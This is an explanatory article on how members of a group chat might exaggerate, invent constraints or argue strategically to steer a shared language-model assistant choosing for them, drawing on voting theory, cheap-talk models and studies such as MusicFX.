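# Strategic exaggeration by group members when a language model combines their wishes

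## One assistant, several people, and wishes written in plain language

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to written requests. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Most people use one alone, but friends or colleagues can also share one to choose something that affects them all, such as a restaurant, a holiday or a meeting time. The assistant then has to turn several people's wishes into one choice, and each person can influence that choice by what they write. Someone who wants Thai food but would be content with pizza may write that they can't stand pizza, which is an example of strategic exaggeration. A person can also invent a constraint, such as an allergy, or argue better than the others.

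Voting theorists studied insincere votes long before language models existed, and designers of group recommender systems (software that suggests films, trips or music to several people at once) faced the same problem. In *More Than the Sum of Its Members*, Jameson (2004) asked how such a system could discourage people from stating their preferences manipulatively, and noted that designers had paid the question very little attention. People mostly filled in forms in those systems, whereas with a language model they write sentences. *Social Choice with Text*, a position paper by Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues (2026), proposes a research agenda for bringing text processing into collective decision procedures.

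### Three friends and a restaurant

Ana, Ben and Chloe have an assistant in their group chat and want to eat together on Friday. Ana writes that she has been craving Thai all week and would be fine with pizza, and she asks the others not to pick sushi. Ben would love sushi, is happy with pizza and doesn't much care for Thai. Chloe leans towards pizza and could live with either of the others. Ben asks the assistant where they are going, and it names a pizzeria and says this is the place that suits everybody.

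The assistant acts here as the aggregator, the system (a language model, or a process containing one) that turns the stated wishes of several people, called members, into one outcome. The three members have equal standing, so none of them is the boss or the host.

Suppose each member's true liking for each option is a number from 0 to 10. Economists call this number the option's utility for that member.

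| | Thai | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Chloe | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 21 | 14 |

Pizza has the highest total, so an aggregator that adds up utilities picks pizza if all three messages are honest and it interprets them correctly. The aggregator receives only the messages, not the table.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem as a formula. Each user i has a weight wᵢ and a utility Uᵢ(a) for every action a the assistant might take. The assistant should choose the action with the largest w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … among the feasible actions, those that break no hard constraint. With equal weights, as among the three friends, this sum is the total in the bottom row. The paper's benchmark fixes the weights, utilities and constraints in advance and tests whether models comply with an explicit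 policy. The paper leaves the general problem of combining preferences to future work. A group choosing a restaurant has no explicit policy, so the assistant has to infer the utilities and constraints from what the members write, and the members know that it does.

### Shared assistants in late 2026

Several companies sell or test assistants that more than one person can address. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), a single Claude serves everyone in a Slack channel (a shared conversation in a workplace chat service), and anyone there can tag it and give it work. Anthropic launched this in June 2026 as a beta for its Team and Enterprise customers. Microsoft is offering a public preview of Microsoft 365 Copilot as a member of group chats in Teams. WhatsApp advertises Meta AI for tasks such as "finding a restaurant everyone in the group chat can agree on", though not all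 users have every feature.

Two other products are being withdrawn. OpenAI began piloting group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, and a user could add up to 20 people, as Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join one since July 9, 2026. Existing groups are read-only in the UK, while those elsewhere can keep exchanging messages for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on. Microsoft is removing the Group Chat feature from its separate Copilot app, account by account, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*. Smaller firms are still entering the market. Wabi opened a shared assistant for groups to the public on October 19, 2026, as EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reported. In an interview for Upscale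 Magazine's *Atlanta’s Dopppel Brings AI Into the Group Chat*, the makers of Dopppel mention deciding where to eat as a use for their group chats.

Some of these products fit the case of equal members better than others. In Teams, only people with a Copilot licence can question the assistant, and it draws its answers from the data of whoever asked, which gives that person an advantage. A Slack channel at work usually includes a manager, so its members aren't all equals. The WhatsApp restaurant example is the closest match. Anthropic, Microsoft and WhatsApp give no rule on their product pages for settling conflicts between members' wishes.

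### Ranking, strength, and three ways to combine them

Ana's ranking is Thai, then pizza, then sushi. The ranking alone doesn't show whether she likes pizza almost as much as Thai or much less. Her utilities show that pizza is 4 points below Thai and sushi is another 6 points below pizza. Procedures for combining wishes differ in how much of this information they use, and three are common enough to need names.

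The highest-total rule adds the members' utilities and picks the option with the largest sum, which is also the option with the highest average when everybody rates every option. Least misery picks the option whose lowest utility is highest. The lowest utilities in the table are 2 for Thai, 6 for pizza and 0 for sushi, so pizza wins again. Pairwise majority uses only rankings and picks the option that beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. Ben and Chloe prefer pizza to Thai, and Ana and Chloe prefer pizza to sushi, so pizza wins a third time.

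Different rules for combining ratings can favour different options. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rate four films. Film A gets 4, 5 and 2, and film B gets 3, 4 and 4, so their totals tie at 11. Least misery favours B because its lowest rating is 3, compared with 2 for A. A majority favours A, which two of the three people rate higher. An assistant that follows no stated rule could therefore choose either film, and a member who wants to influence it may have to guess how it will decide.

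### Three tactics

A misreport is a false statement of one's wishes, made to change the outcome. Exaggeration is a misreport that overstates how much one likes or dislikes an option. Ana might write, "Honestly I can't stand pizza, Thai is the only thing I'd enjoy." If the aggregator adds utilities and reads this as a 0 for pizza, pizza's total falls from 21 to 15, and Thai wins with 17. Ana's true utility is then 10 instead of the 6 she would have got by being honest, while Ben's drops from 7 to 2 and Chloe's from 8 to 5.

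People can have a motive to exaggerate even about things they hardly care about. Jameson describes a holiday planner in which Claudia is indifferent to having a sauna while two fellow travellers want one. If she honestly answers "don't care", the group favours the sauna, and getting it may mean giving up something she does want. She may therefore be tempted to mark strong disapproval to cancel out the other two.

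A false veto is a preference that a member presents as a hard constraint, such as an invented allergy or appointment. Ana, for example, could say, "I'm allergic to dairy, so pizza is out for me." Exaggeration only changes a utility in the formula above, and the change may be too small to work. If Ana had given pizza a 2, it would only have tied with Thai. A veto removes pizza from the feasible options, however much Ben and Chloe like it, and Thai then beats sushi by 17 to 14. Vetoing pizza would hurt Ben, because the group would then choose Thai, the option he likes least. To get sushi, he would have to veto Thai as well.

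Advocacy is argument meant to move the aggregator toward one's own option, whether or not anything in it is false. Ana could write, "The Thai place is the quietest of the three, and we had pizza last time." Both claims may be true, but she chose them because they favour Thai.

How often members would exaggerate surely depends on what is at stake. Lubos and colleagues mention hidden agendas, where people withhold or distort their preferences, as a problem in strategy meetings, recruitment and funding decisions. They also say that people accept group decision software more readily for choosing restaurants and meeting dates.

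### Strategy-proofness

A rule is strategy-proof if no member can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. One profitable lie in one situation is enough to fail this standard. The highest-total rule fails because Ana gains by reporting 0 for pizza. Least misery also fails, because the same report makes the lowest numbers 2 for Thai, 0 for pizza and 0 for sushi, so Thai wins.

Pairwise majority is harder to manipulate through exaggeration here. Ana can overstate her dislike of pizza without changing the result, as long as she still ranks it above sushi. If she ranks it below sushi, Thai beats sushi, sushi beats pizza and pizza beats Thai, each by two votes to one, so there is no winner. Whether the lie helps Ana then depends on how the aggregator breaks the deadlock. Choosing among the three at random with equal odds would be worth (10 + 6 + 0) / 3, about 5.3, to her, which is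 less than the 6 she had for certain. A tie-break that favoured Thai would give her 10.

Some rules meet the standard for certain kinds of question. Jameson's planner could use the median, which is the middle of the three members' ratings for each feature of the holiday. If two members want the sauna and Claudia is neutral, the median is the lower of the other two ratings, and it stays the same if Claudia claims to hate the sauna. The drawback is that the median ignores how strongly members feel. In one of Jameson's examples, it took no account of a member's strong dislike of a beauty farm. Choosing among three restaurants is harder than setting a point on a scale, because the impossibility theorems of voting theory leave very few strategy-proof rules for it.

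### What free text adds to ratings

Ratings carry little information. A viewer who gives a film 3 out of 5 might mean several things, but a comment like "I loved the plot but hated the violence" (an example from Lubos and colleagues) also applies to films nobody has rated yet. In text, people can also distinguish a dislike from a constraint. On a form, Ana's 0 for sushi looks the same whether she finds it dull or eating it would put her in hospital. Text also conveys tone, such as enthusiasm, politeness, irritation or humour.

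Wishes written in plain language have no common scale. Chloe may write "fine" about something she would rate 8, and Ben may write "I'd love that" about a 6. A member who habitually writes in superlatives can shift the outcome without meaning to, and the aggregator cannot reliably tell this from deliberate exaggeration. A form has the same weakness, since one person's 7 need not equal another's, but its maximum of 10 limits the damage. Under the highest-total rule and the 0-to-10 scale, Ben cannot gain by misreporting. Ana and Chloe alone give Thai 15 points, and sushi cannot get past 14 even with his full 10. Text has no such limit, so if an assistant treated an impassioned plea from Ben as 12 for sushi and 0 for the other two, sushi would have 16, Thai 15 and pizza 14.

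An assistant may well do no arithmetic of this kind, and then tone could matter in ways that are harder to trace. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without an explicit rule for conflicts may favour assertive wording, and Lubos and colleagues expect models may over-represent dominant opinions. Both are conjectures, but the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested give some technical reason to take them seriously. Those interfaces had no separate slots for different users, so the researchers put everybody's messages into one block of text with names attached. A member who writes five messages fills more of that block than one who writes a single line.

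### Why advocacy is the hard case

Exaggeration and false vetoes can in principle be detected, because what a member states differs from what they truly want. Advocacy involves no such discrepancy. Jameson distinguishes two functions of the arguments that members attach to their ratings. One is to persuade the other members, perhaps by telling them something they didn't know. The second is to explain a preference that the others have no reason to share, as in "I can't go hiking, because of an injury".

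Suppose one member of a group planning a weekend writes that a bad knee rules out hiking. If the aggregator ignores the reason and counts the message as one low rating for hiking among several high ones, it may choose a hike despite the injury. If it gives weight to the reason instead, it will give the same weight to a healthy member who claims a bad knee because they would rather go to the beach. The two messages can be identical word for word, so reading them more carefully won't distinguish them. That requires something outside the text, such as a fact about the knee or something the person must give up to make the claim.

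Persuasion causes a further problem because it can change what people truly want. If Chloe learns from Ana that the Thai place has a garden, her 5 may become an 8, leaving Thai and pizza nearly tied (20 to 21) without anyone having lied. An aggregator that treated every such shift as manipulation would defeat part of the purpose of discussion. But some people argue better than others, and if the outcome follows the best-written message, equal standing does little for a member who writes badly or in a second language.

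It also matters who else reads the argument. In a shared thread, Ben can reply that they had burgers last time, not pizza. Yang and colleagues give each user a private session with the assistant. In a set-up like that, nobody who knows better would see Ana's claim before it reached the aggregator.

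## What the impossibility theorems say about such an assistant

Ana could gain by lying under the highest-total rule and under least misery, and also under pairwise majority if a tie broke in her favor. Every rule that picks a winner from three or more options without using chance sometimes rewards a lie, unless it gives one person all the power. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is about rankings, but Gibbard derived it from a broader theorem that also covers people who send paragraphs of text.

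### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem applies when every member submits a ranking, any ranking is allowed, and the rule picks exactly one option without using chance. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state that with three or more options, either one fixed member (a dictator) always gets their favourite, or some option can never win, or some member can sometimes do better by misreporting. Removing options helps only if at most two remain. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, counts only options that can win towards the three, and notes that the theorem holds whether or not voters may rank options as tied.

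A case with only Ana and Ben shows why. Suppose a rule is strategy-proof and any of the three restaurants can win. If Ana and Ben both put the same restaurant first, the rule must choose it. With Ana's ranking fixed, Ben's menu is the set of restaurants he could get chosen by changing his own ranking. If Ben is honest, he must get the restaurant he likes best on this menu, since otherwise he could do better by lying. Ana's favourite is always on the menu, because Ben could put it first too.

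Ben's menu can depend only on Ana's first choice. Suppose two of Ana's possible rankings both start with Thai, but sushi is on Ben's menu for only one of them. If Ben ranks sushi first and Thai second, he gets sushi under that ranking and Thai under the other. If Ana's true ranking is the one that leads to sushi, she will submit the other and get Thai, her favourite.

The menu also cannot have exactly two items. Suppose that when Ana puts Thai first, Ben can get Thai or pizza but not sushi. Ana's true ranking is Thai first, then sushi, then pizza, and Ben's is sushi first, then pizza, then Thai. Ben gets pizza, which Ana likes least. If she had claimed to want sushi most, it would have won because both put it first, so she would gain by lying.

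That leaves menus with only Ana's favourite and menus with all three restaurants, and a rule can't mix the two. Suppose Ben's menu is Thai alone when Ana names Thai, and everything when she names pizza. If she likes pizza best and sushi least, and Ben wants sushi, she does better by naming Thai. So either Ben must always accept Ana's favourite, which makes her the dictator, or he can always choose freely, which makes him the dictator. Adding members one at a time extends the result to larger groups. Gibbard's own proof instead used Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining rankings (Vlek, 2009, *Allan Gibbard*, lecture slides).

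### Majority voting and its tie-break

Under pairwise majority, Ana had to lie about the order of her wishes, not their strength. Falsely ranking sushi above pizza created a cycle in which every restaurant lost one contest, so the tie-break decided the winner.

Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule is manipulable before saying how it breaks ties. Ana gains from her lie if the tie-break favours Thai, but loses a little on average if it is a random draw. If she had valued pizza at less than 5, she would have gained on average even with a random draw, because the average of 10, 0 and her value for pizza would have been higher than that value. An assistant faced with such a cycle will still name a restaurant, and whatever determines its choice, perhaps the order in which the members wrote, is its tie-break.

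A tie-break that always favours pizza would stop Ana, but it would let somebody else gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose that on another evening Ana still ranks the options Thai, pizza, sushi, while Chloe ranks them sushi, Thai, pizza and Ben ranks them pizza, Thai, sushi. If everyone votes honestly, Thai wins because it beats each of the others by two to one. If Ben moves Thai to the bottom of his list, sushi beats Thai, pizza beats sushi and Thai beats pizza. The tie-break then selects pizza, Ben's favourite.

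### Why the theorem reaches free text

Members of the group chat write sentences rather than submit rankings, and the assistant may ask a question back. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) covers this kind of communication as well as ballots, because it proves its result for game forms, which are fixed procedures that turn people's actions, of whatever kind, into an outcome. An assistant that always gives the same answer to the same messages is a game form whose permitted actions are texts. A conversation with several turns is one too, because each member's action can be a complete plan for how to reply to each possible message.

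Gibbard asked whether each member of a group has a dominant strategy, meaning an action that serves them at least as well as any other, whatever the rest do. He called a game form straightforward if every member has a dominant strategy for every preference they might hold. He proved that any straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a member who can force any of those outcomes by choosing the right action. So if an assistant can produce at least three outcomes and has no dictator, at least one member could hold preferences for which their best message depends on what the others write.

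Vlek points out that a game form has no built-in notion of honesty. A message counts as a lie only under an added convention that fixes which message honestly expresses each preference. Suppose a designer published such a convention ("rate each place from 0 to 10 and mention allergies") and following it were always best. The assistant and the convention together would then be a strategy-proof voting rule, which the theorem excludes. Rewording the instructions to members can't change that, and neither can training the assistant to discount suspicious messages, because the discounting is itself part of how messages lead to outcomes.

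The theorem covers exaggeration, false vetoes and advocacy, since each is a choice of what to write. It is less informative about advocacy, because it implies that some member will need to adapt their message to the others' but does not settle whether the best message contains anything false. Ana might pick a different true argument when she sees what Ben has written.

### Honest reports from a strategic procedure

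The revelation principle, a general result in economics, sounds more encouraging. As Conitzer and Walsh summarise it, for any procedure with a good equilibrium there is another with the same outcomes in which people report their preferences directly and have no incentive to misreport. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. The new procedure applies people's strategies for them. If Ana would have exaggerated in a certain way, the assistant can take her honest ratings and exaggerate them that way for her, and do the same for Ben and Chloe.

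The revelation principle gives the group honest reports, but the outcomes are the same as when everybody was strategic under the original procedure. It also guarantees less than strategy-proofness, because telling the truth is best only on average, given what a member expects the others to want, and may still be a mistake in a particular case. Conitzer and Walsh mention a stronger version that produces a strategy-proof procedure, but only if everybody has a dominant strategy in the original one. Gibbard's theorem rules that out when there are three or more possible outcomes and no dictator.

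Critics also object that the principle assumes people can work out their best strategy, however hard the calculation. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2004 that in some cases a procedure that isn't truthful does at least as well as any truthful one, and strictly better when its users can't compute their best lies. An assistant could in principle benefit from this, but only as long as the group's members remain unsophisticated.

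### Assistants that answer differently each time

So far, the same messages have always led to the same restaurant. But language models usually generate text by drawing each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so a second run may end in a different choice. The messages then determine a lottery, which assigns each option a probability. Gibbard studied this case for rankings without ties in 1977. Under his strict standard, a rule is strategy-proof only if an honest ranking gives a member the highest expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) for every set of utilities that fits the ranking.

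Some lotteries are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. One draws a ballot at random and chooses the option at the top of it. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard called these examples unattractive, and proved that every strategy-proof scheme is a random mixture of similar schemes, each of which either depends on only one person's ballot or can choose only between two options fixed in advance.

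The fault in drawing two options is that a third of the draws would leave out pizza even if all three friends wanted it most. If the group insists that an option never wins when everybody prefers the same alternative to it, and there are at least three options, only random dictatorship remains, in which each member has a fixed probability of deciding alone. Equal probabilities respect the members' equal standing, but the rule ignores compromises. All three friends would do better with pizza for certain, which is worth 6 to Ana, 7 to Ben and 8 to Chloe, than with a draw among their favourites, which is worth 5.3, 6.3 and 5.7. Gibbard also showed that if the group demands a lottery that no other lottery beats for every member, one fixed member must always decide alone.

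These results assume that people submit rankings. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends them to arbitrary actions, provided that there are finitely many people, options and possible actions. Every language model has a maximum input length, which allows only finitely many messages, so a sampling assistant meets the condition. If every member has a dominant message whatever their utilities, and members use only a set of messages that includes a dominant one for each possible set of utilities, then the assistant is equivalent to a random mixture of procedures that only one person can influence and procedures with two possible outcomes.

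Asking members how strongly they prefer the options, as well as how they rank them, does not help. Aanund Hylland showed this in an unpublished 1980 paper, and *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. The result applies when there are at least three options and every member has a single favourite and compares lotteries by expected utility. Members report utilities on a scale from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and the procedure turns the reports into a lottery. If the procedure always chooses the option that everybody likes best, whenever there is one, it is strategy-proof only if it is a random dictatorship. Such a procedure therefore has to ignore the information it collects about strength to stay strategy-proof.

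Most people would want an assistant to respect unanimous first choices and sometimes to propose a place that suits everybody but is nobody's favourite. A random dictatorship never chooses such a place. Hylland's theorem therefore implies that if an assistant does both, even if it proposes such places only occasionally, some member can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Dutta and colleagues found one exception to the theorem, which relies on people having utilities that differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If true utilities can only fall on a coarse grid, other strategy-proof procedures exist. In their example with two people and three options, a compromise that both rate at least halfway up the scale can win with a probability of up to a third when utilities rise in steps of a half, and up to a fifth when they rise in steps of a quarter. This probability shrinks towards zero as the grid becomes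 finer. A form with only three boxes wouldn't be enough to create the exception, because people's true utilities could still fall between the boxes.

### Ana's exaggeration and Ben's reply

Ana's exaggeration got her Thai under the highest-total rule because the others reported their wishes honestly. Ben can respond with a false report of his own.

| | Thai | Pizza | Sushi | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
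| Everyone honest | 17 | 21 | 14 | Pizza |
| Ana reports 10, 0, 0 | 17 | 15 | 14 | Thai |
| Ben replies with 0, 10, 10 | 15 | 18 | 14 | Pizza |

Ben is left with a utility of 2 unless he responds. His best reply is to exaggerate his liking for the compromise, pizza, by reporting 0 for Thai and 10 for both pizza and sushi. Pizza then wins with 18, and his utility returns to 7. If he instead reports 10 for sushi and 0 for the other two, Thai still wins with 15, against 14 for sushi and 8 for pizza.

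After that, nobody can improve the result by acting alone. Ana can't raise Thai above 15, and Chloe already has her favourite. The group gets the same result as it would have if everyone had been honest, but Ana has claimed to hate pizza and Ben has claimed to love it. Ben's reply would also have been harmless if Ana had been honest, since pizza would have won with 24, so he could send it as a precaution without knowing what she had written.

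The good outcome depends on Ben noticing. Conitzer and Walsh list several reasons to care about manipulation even where it seems to cancel out. Less informed voters lose influence, voters put effort into tactics, and nobody learns how popular the options really were. The first seems the most serious in a group of three friends, because a member who answers the assistant truthfully loses influence to one who is more skilled at manipulation.

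Ben can't counter a false veto by exaggerating his scores. If Ana claims a dairy allergy, pizza is excluded, and even if Ben gives Thai 0 and sushi 10, sushi loses to Thai by 14 to 15. He could invent a reason to exclude Thai as well. The group would then eat sushi, which has the lowest true total of the three options, 14, and gives Ana 0. Two false vetoes can therefore leave the group much worse off than two exaggerations.

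### When overstating pays on a rating scale

Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, studied whether strategic voters always go to the ends of the scale under rules that add up points. In their model of large elections, a voter treats the chance of a close race between any two candidates as fixed. The voter's expected gain from a ballot is found by multiplying, for each pair of candidates, the chance of a close race by the difference in points and the difference in utility, then adding the results. This sum is linear in the points given to each candidate, so the voter does best by giving each one the maximum or the minimum. A fine scale and a simple yes-or-no for each candidate therefore produce the same equilibria.

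The argument fails in small groups, where a single ballot can change which races are close. Suppose Ana's honest ratings are 10 for Thai, 6 for pizza and 0 for sushi, and she is deciding whether to misreport her rating for pizza. She thinks two situations are equally likely. In the first, Ben and Chloe together give Thai 14 points, pizza 16 and sushi 10. In the second, they give Thai 3, pizza 10 and sushi 14. If Ana gives pizza 0, she gets Thai in the first situation and sushi in the second, worth 5 to her on average. If she gives it 10, she gets pizza both times, worth 6. If she gives it her honest 6, she gets Thai in the first and pizza in the second, worth 8 on average. Any other number between 4 and 8 would give the same result.

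A group of friends is surely closer to a small electorate than to a national election. The earlier working paper *Overstating* also found that voters in small electorates need not overstate, and that finer grades barely change who can win there. Neither paper covers free text, which has no top mark. The case for moderation depends on Ana knowing what effect a score of 6 will have, but when she writes in words, she can only guess how many points "fairly happy with pizza" is worth.

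### What costless claims can still convey

The theorems so far concern what a member can gain. A separate theory, of what economists call cheap talk, covers how much a listener can learn from claims that take no effort to make and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who acts on the sender's message in a way that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth.

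For example, suppose the true strength of Ana's wish is a number from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The assistant wants to give the wish a weight equal to its strength, and Ana wants one point more. Both judge how bad an error is by its square. If the assistant believed her numbers, she would add 1, and if it then subtracted 1, she would add 2. Precise numbers are therefore useless, but two broad claims can still be informative. Suppose "mild" covers 0 to 3 and "strong" covers 3 to 10. The assistant responds to each with the middle of the range, 1.5 or 6.5. At a true strength of 3, Ana wants 4, which is equally far from both responses, so she prefers to say "mild" below 3 and "strong" above it. With these numbers there is no equilibrium with three ranges. If she wanted 2.5 points more instead of 1, even two would be impossible, and the assistant could learn nothing from what she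 wrote about strength.

How much honest information survives depends on how far interests diverge. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, full honesty is possible when sender and receiver want the same thing, but messages convey nothing useful when one's gain is exactly the other's loss. Friends choosing dinner are somewhere in between. An assistant that aims for the best total for the group has no reason to doubt Ana when she asks to avoid sushi, because sushi is also the group's worst choice, but it has good reason to doubt her account of how dreadful pizza would be.

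The theory fits a claim like "I'd be miserable" better than one like "the Thai place is the quietest". *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end are models in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie. A good deal of advocacy is closer to the verifiable end, because anyone can check facts about a restaurant.

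A chat assistant also differs from the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model, who knows the sender's motives and interprets every message accordingly. A language model's way of interpreting messages comes from its training. If it takes members' claims about how strongly they feel at face value, the outcome tilts towards whoever exaggerates. If it discounts every strong claim, it also discounts the claim of a member who really would be miserable and has no stronger words left to use.

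### How common, how large and how easy

An assistant that is not strategy-proof can still give members little reason to lie on an ordinary evening. For example, three people choosing among three restaurants can each rank them in six ways, which gives 216 combinations. Under pairwise majority with a tie-break that always favours the same restaurant, some member can gain by lying in 24 of these, or 11%. In half of those 24, the honest votes already form a cycle. In the rest, a member can create one by lying, as Ana did.

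Counting every combination of preferences equally gives only a crude estimate of how often lying helps, since real preferences have patterns. Conitzer and Walsh make this objection to much of the research on the subject. They also describe a 2012 result by Mossel and Rácz for randomly drawn rankings. If a rule for three or more options is far enough from the non-manipulable ones, the share of manipulable cases can't shrink faster than a certain polynomial rate as the numbers of voters and options grow. Opportunities to manipulate such a rule therefore aren't extremely rare, but the result gives no useful percentage for a chat with three members.

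The theorems also don't show how large the gain is. Ana gained 4 points by exaggerating, and the others lost 8 between them. In a group that likes all the options about equally, a successful liar might gain almost nothing.

To find a lie that works, a member must know the others' wishes and the rule for combining them. Some researchers hoped the calculation would deter people, because for certain voting rules it is intractable in the worst case. Conitzer and Walsh doubt that this offers much protection. With few options there are few rankings to try (six for three restaurants), and simple methods often succeed even on the hard rules. In a shared thread, the last person to write has also seen everyone else's wishes. Free text allows far more than six possible messages. A member needs only one that works, but can't reliably predict how the assistant will respond to it.

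### Ways around the theorems

Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, and a group can sometimes avoid them. The simplest way is to decide between two options by majority rule, because members then always do best by voting for the one they prefer and gain nothing by exaggerating. But if the assistant reads everyone's messages, narrows fifty restaurants down to two and then holds a vote, the whole process still has many possible outcomes, and members can word their messages tactically to influence the shortlist.

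Another way is to restrict preferences. If options lie on a line and each member's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that they like an option less the farther it is from their favourite in either direction, choosing the median favourite is strategy-proof. The friends' preferences fit this pattern if the restaurants are ordered Thai, pizza, sushi, and the median favourite is pizza. We can't assume that other groups' preferences over cuisines will fit it too, though it is more plausible for prices, starting times and distances. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a designer can't make preferences single-peaked by rejecting votes that don't fit, since this only forces people to misreport.

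Payments also change the problem, because members then care about what they pay as well as what the group chooses. Checks on claims change it too. Gibbard's theorem assumes that any member can send any message, which is no longer true if members must provide evidence of an allergy to claim one.

Shared interests may be the most important exception among friends. If Ana counts each point that Ben and Chloe lose as more than half a point of her own, exaggerating is no longer worthwhile, because she gains 4 points and they together lose 8. A small preference for honesty has less effect, because it matters only when lying would not change the outcome. Even so, Conitzer and Walsh report experiments on simple first-choice voting in which adding such a preference to the model greatly reduced the number of equilibria.

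Randomness in a model's answers doesn't get around the impossibility theorems, because Gibbard's results on lotteries already cover it. Exaggeration could still be harder if members have no idea how the assistant weighs their messages, since they may not find a profitable lie, or may find one that backfires. Conitzer and Walsh mention research on leaving it ambiguous which of several voting rules will apply, and on how hard it then is to pick a vote that succeeds under all of them.

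In the friends' case, Ana can gain by exaggerating even if she knows only that the assistant uses the highest total, least misery or pairwise majority. Suppose she reports 10 for Thai, 1 for pizza and 0 for sushi. The totals become 17, 16 and 14, so Thai wins. Under least misery, the lowest ratings are 2, 1 and 0, so Thai also wins. Under pairwise majority, pizza wins as before because she still ranks the options in her true order. She gains 4 points under each of the first two rules and loses nothing under the third.

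## What people do when a system combines their stated wishes

In theory, Ana can gain by lying, but only observation can show whether people would bother to lie. Some early evidence comes from MusicFX, a system that chose the music in a gym in Northbrook, Illinois, in the 1990s. Two of its users found a way to manipulate it on the first day.

### The gym where one rating changed the music

*MUSICFX* (McCarthy and Anagnost, 1998) describes a system in which members rated 91 music stations from −2 ("I hate this music") to +2 ("I love this music") and swiped a badge on arrival to record their presence. To score a station, the system added 2 to the rating of each person present, squared each result and added up the squares. It then picked one of the top few stations at random, with better odds for higher scores. The staff could also switch on a filter that excluded every station that anyone present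 had rated −2, which made that rating a veto.

The designers at first recommended using the filter. On the first day, each designer separately saw a member discover that changing the current station's rating to −2 made the system switch stations immediately. They then advised the staff to turn the filter off. When one of the two members tried to show off the trick the next day, it no longer worked.

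These members may not have been lying. McCarthy and Anagnost say people often lowered a station's rating because they heard it and disliked it. But someone who shows others the trick probably enjoys the control as much as avoiding the music.

With the filter off, falsely claiming to hate a station had much less effect. Because of the squaring, lowering a station from 0 to −2 took away only 4 points, while raising one from +1 to +2 added 7. Two members tried exaggerating upward by changing their ratings for polka from −2 to +2. This added 32 points, but most of the seven other people exercising presumably hated polka, and the station stayed out of the top few. Another member liked unusual stations such as Hawaiian and flamenco music, but when other people were there he sometimes misreported his tastes so that something more popular could play.

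These anecdotes show that some people will manipulate a system for very little gain, but not how many people will. McCarthy and Anagnost describe the gym's members as technology-savvy and say that several were keen to get "their" music played. Over six weeks, 170 members logged in and made 103 changes to their ratings, but it is unknown how many of those changes were honest.

The filter also failed for a reason unrelated to lying. When the staff tried it again later, it usually left only one or two stations, and sometimes none, once about ten people were present. Three members had each rated 88 of the 91 stations −2, so any one of them could have excluded almost everything. An assistant that drops every restaurant somebody "can't stand" would work the same way. It would run out of options less often in a group of three, but a single false veto would be just as effective.

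Before MusicFX, the gym's staff chose the stations by hand and played only the three that drew the fewest complaints. This arrangement resembles a chat assistant more closely than MusicFX's ratings do, because people stated their wishes in their own words and those who complained the most had the most influence.

### Friends on an imaginary holiday

People who plan a holiday together usually know each other, whereas gym members may be near strangers. Jameson showed 22 technically oriented students a screen from his travel planner and asked them to enter their hotel preferences, once independently and once while seeing the ratings of an imaginary fellow traveller. Very few were inclined to exaggerate their preferences, and they didn't suspect their friends of it either. Most said they would worry about manipulation in a group whose members knew and trusted each other less.

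The study is too small and too hypothetical to show how often friends exaggerate. Nobody was going on the holiday, so nobody stood to gain, and people may not like to admit that they would deceive their friends. Jameson gives no number for "very few", but even a count of zero would not show that manipulators are rare. If one person in eight were a manipulator, a random sample of 22 would contain none about 5% of the time, and about a third of all groups of three would include at least one.

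The contrast between friends and strangers is more informative because the same students gave both answers. The students were describing what they expected of other people, which can affect behaviour. A member who trusts the others has less reason to exaggerate as a precaution, the way Ben could.

The students also tended to move their own ratings towards those of the imaginary traveller. Their comments indicated that they wanted to avoid unnecessary differences and make agreement easier. If their true wishes stayed the same, this is also misreporting, but its purpose is the opposite of Ana's. An assistant that combines friends' wishes may therefore have to deal with understatement at least as often as exaggeration. If Ana writes that sushi would be fine because Ben seems so keen on it, the assistant cannot tell that her true utility for it is 0.

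### Averages in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments more closely resemble a group whose members don't trust each other. Experimenters pay participants according to the outcome, and they can see every misreport because they assign the preferences. *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 168 students in groups of 21. Each student was given a position on a line from 0 to 20 and then chose a number in that range. The outcome was the average of the chosen numbers, and students earned more the closer it was to their own position. The instructions never mentioned voting or parties.

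A participant who wants the average to be 15 and expects the others to average 10 should choose 20. Answering honestly with 15 would bring the average to about 10.2, while choosing 20 would bring it to about 10.5. In equilibrium, everyone who wants an average above 10 chooses 20 and everyone who wants one below 10 chooses 0.

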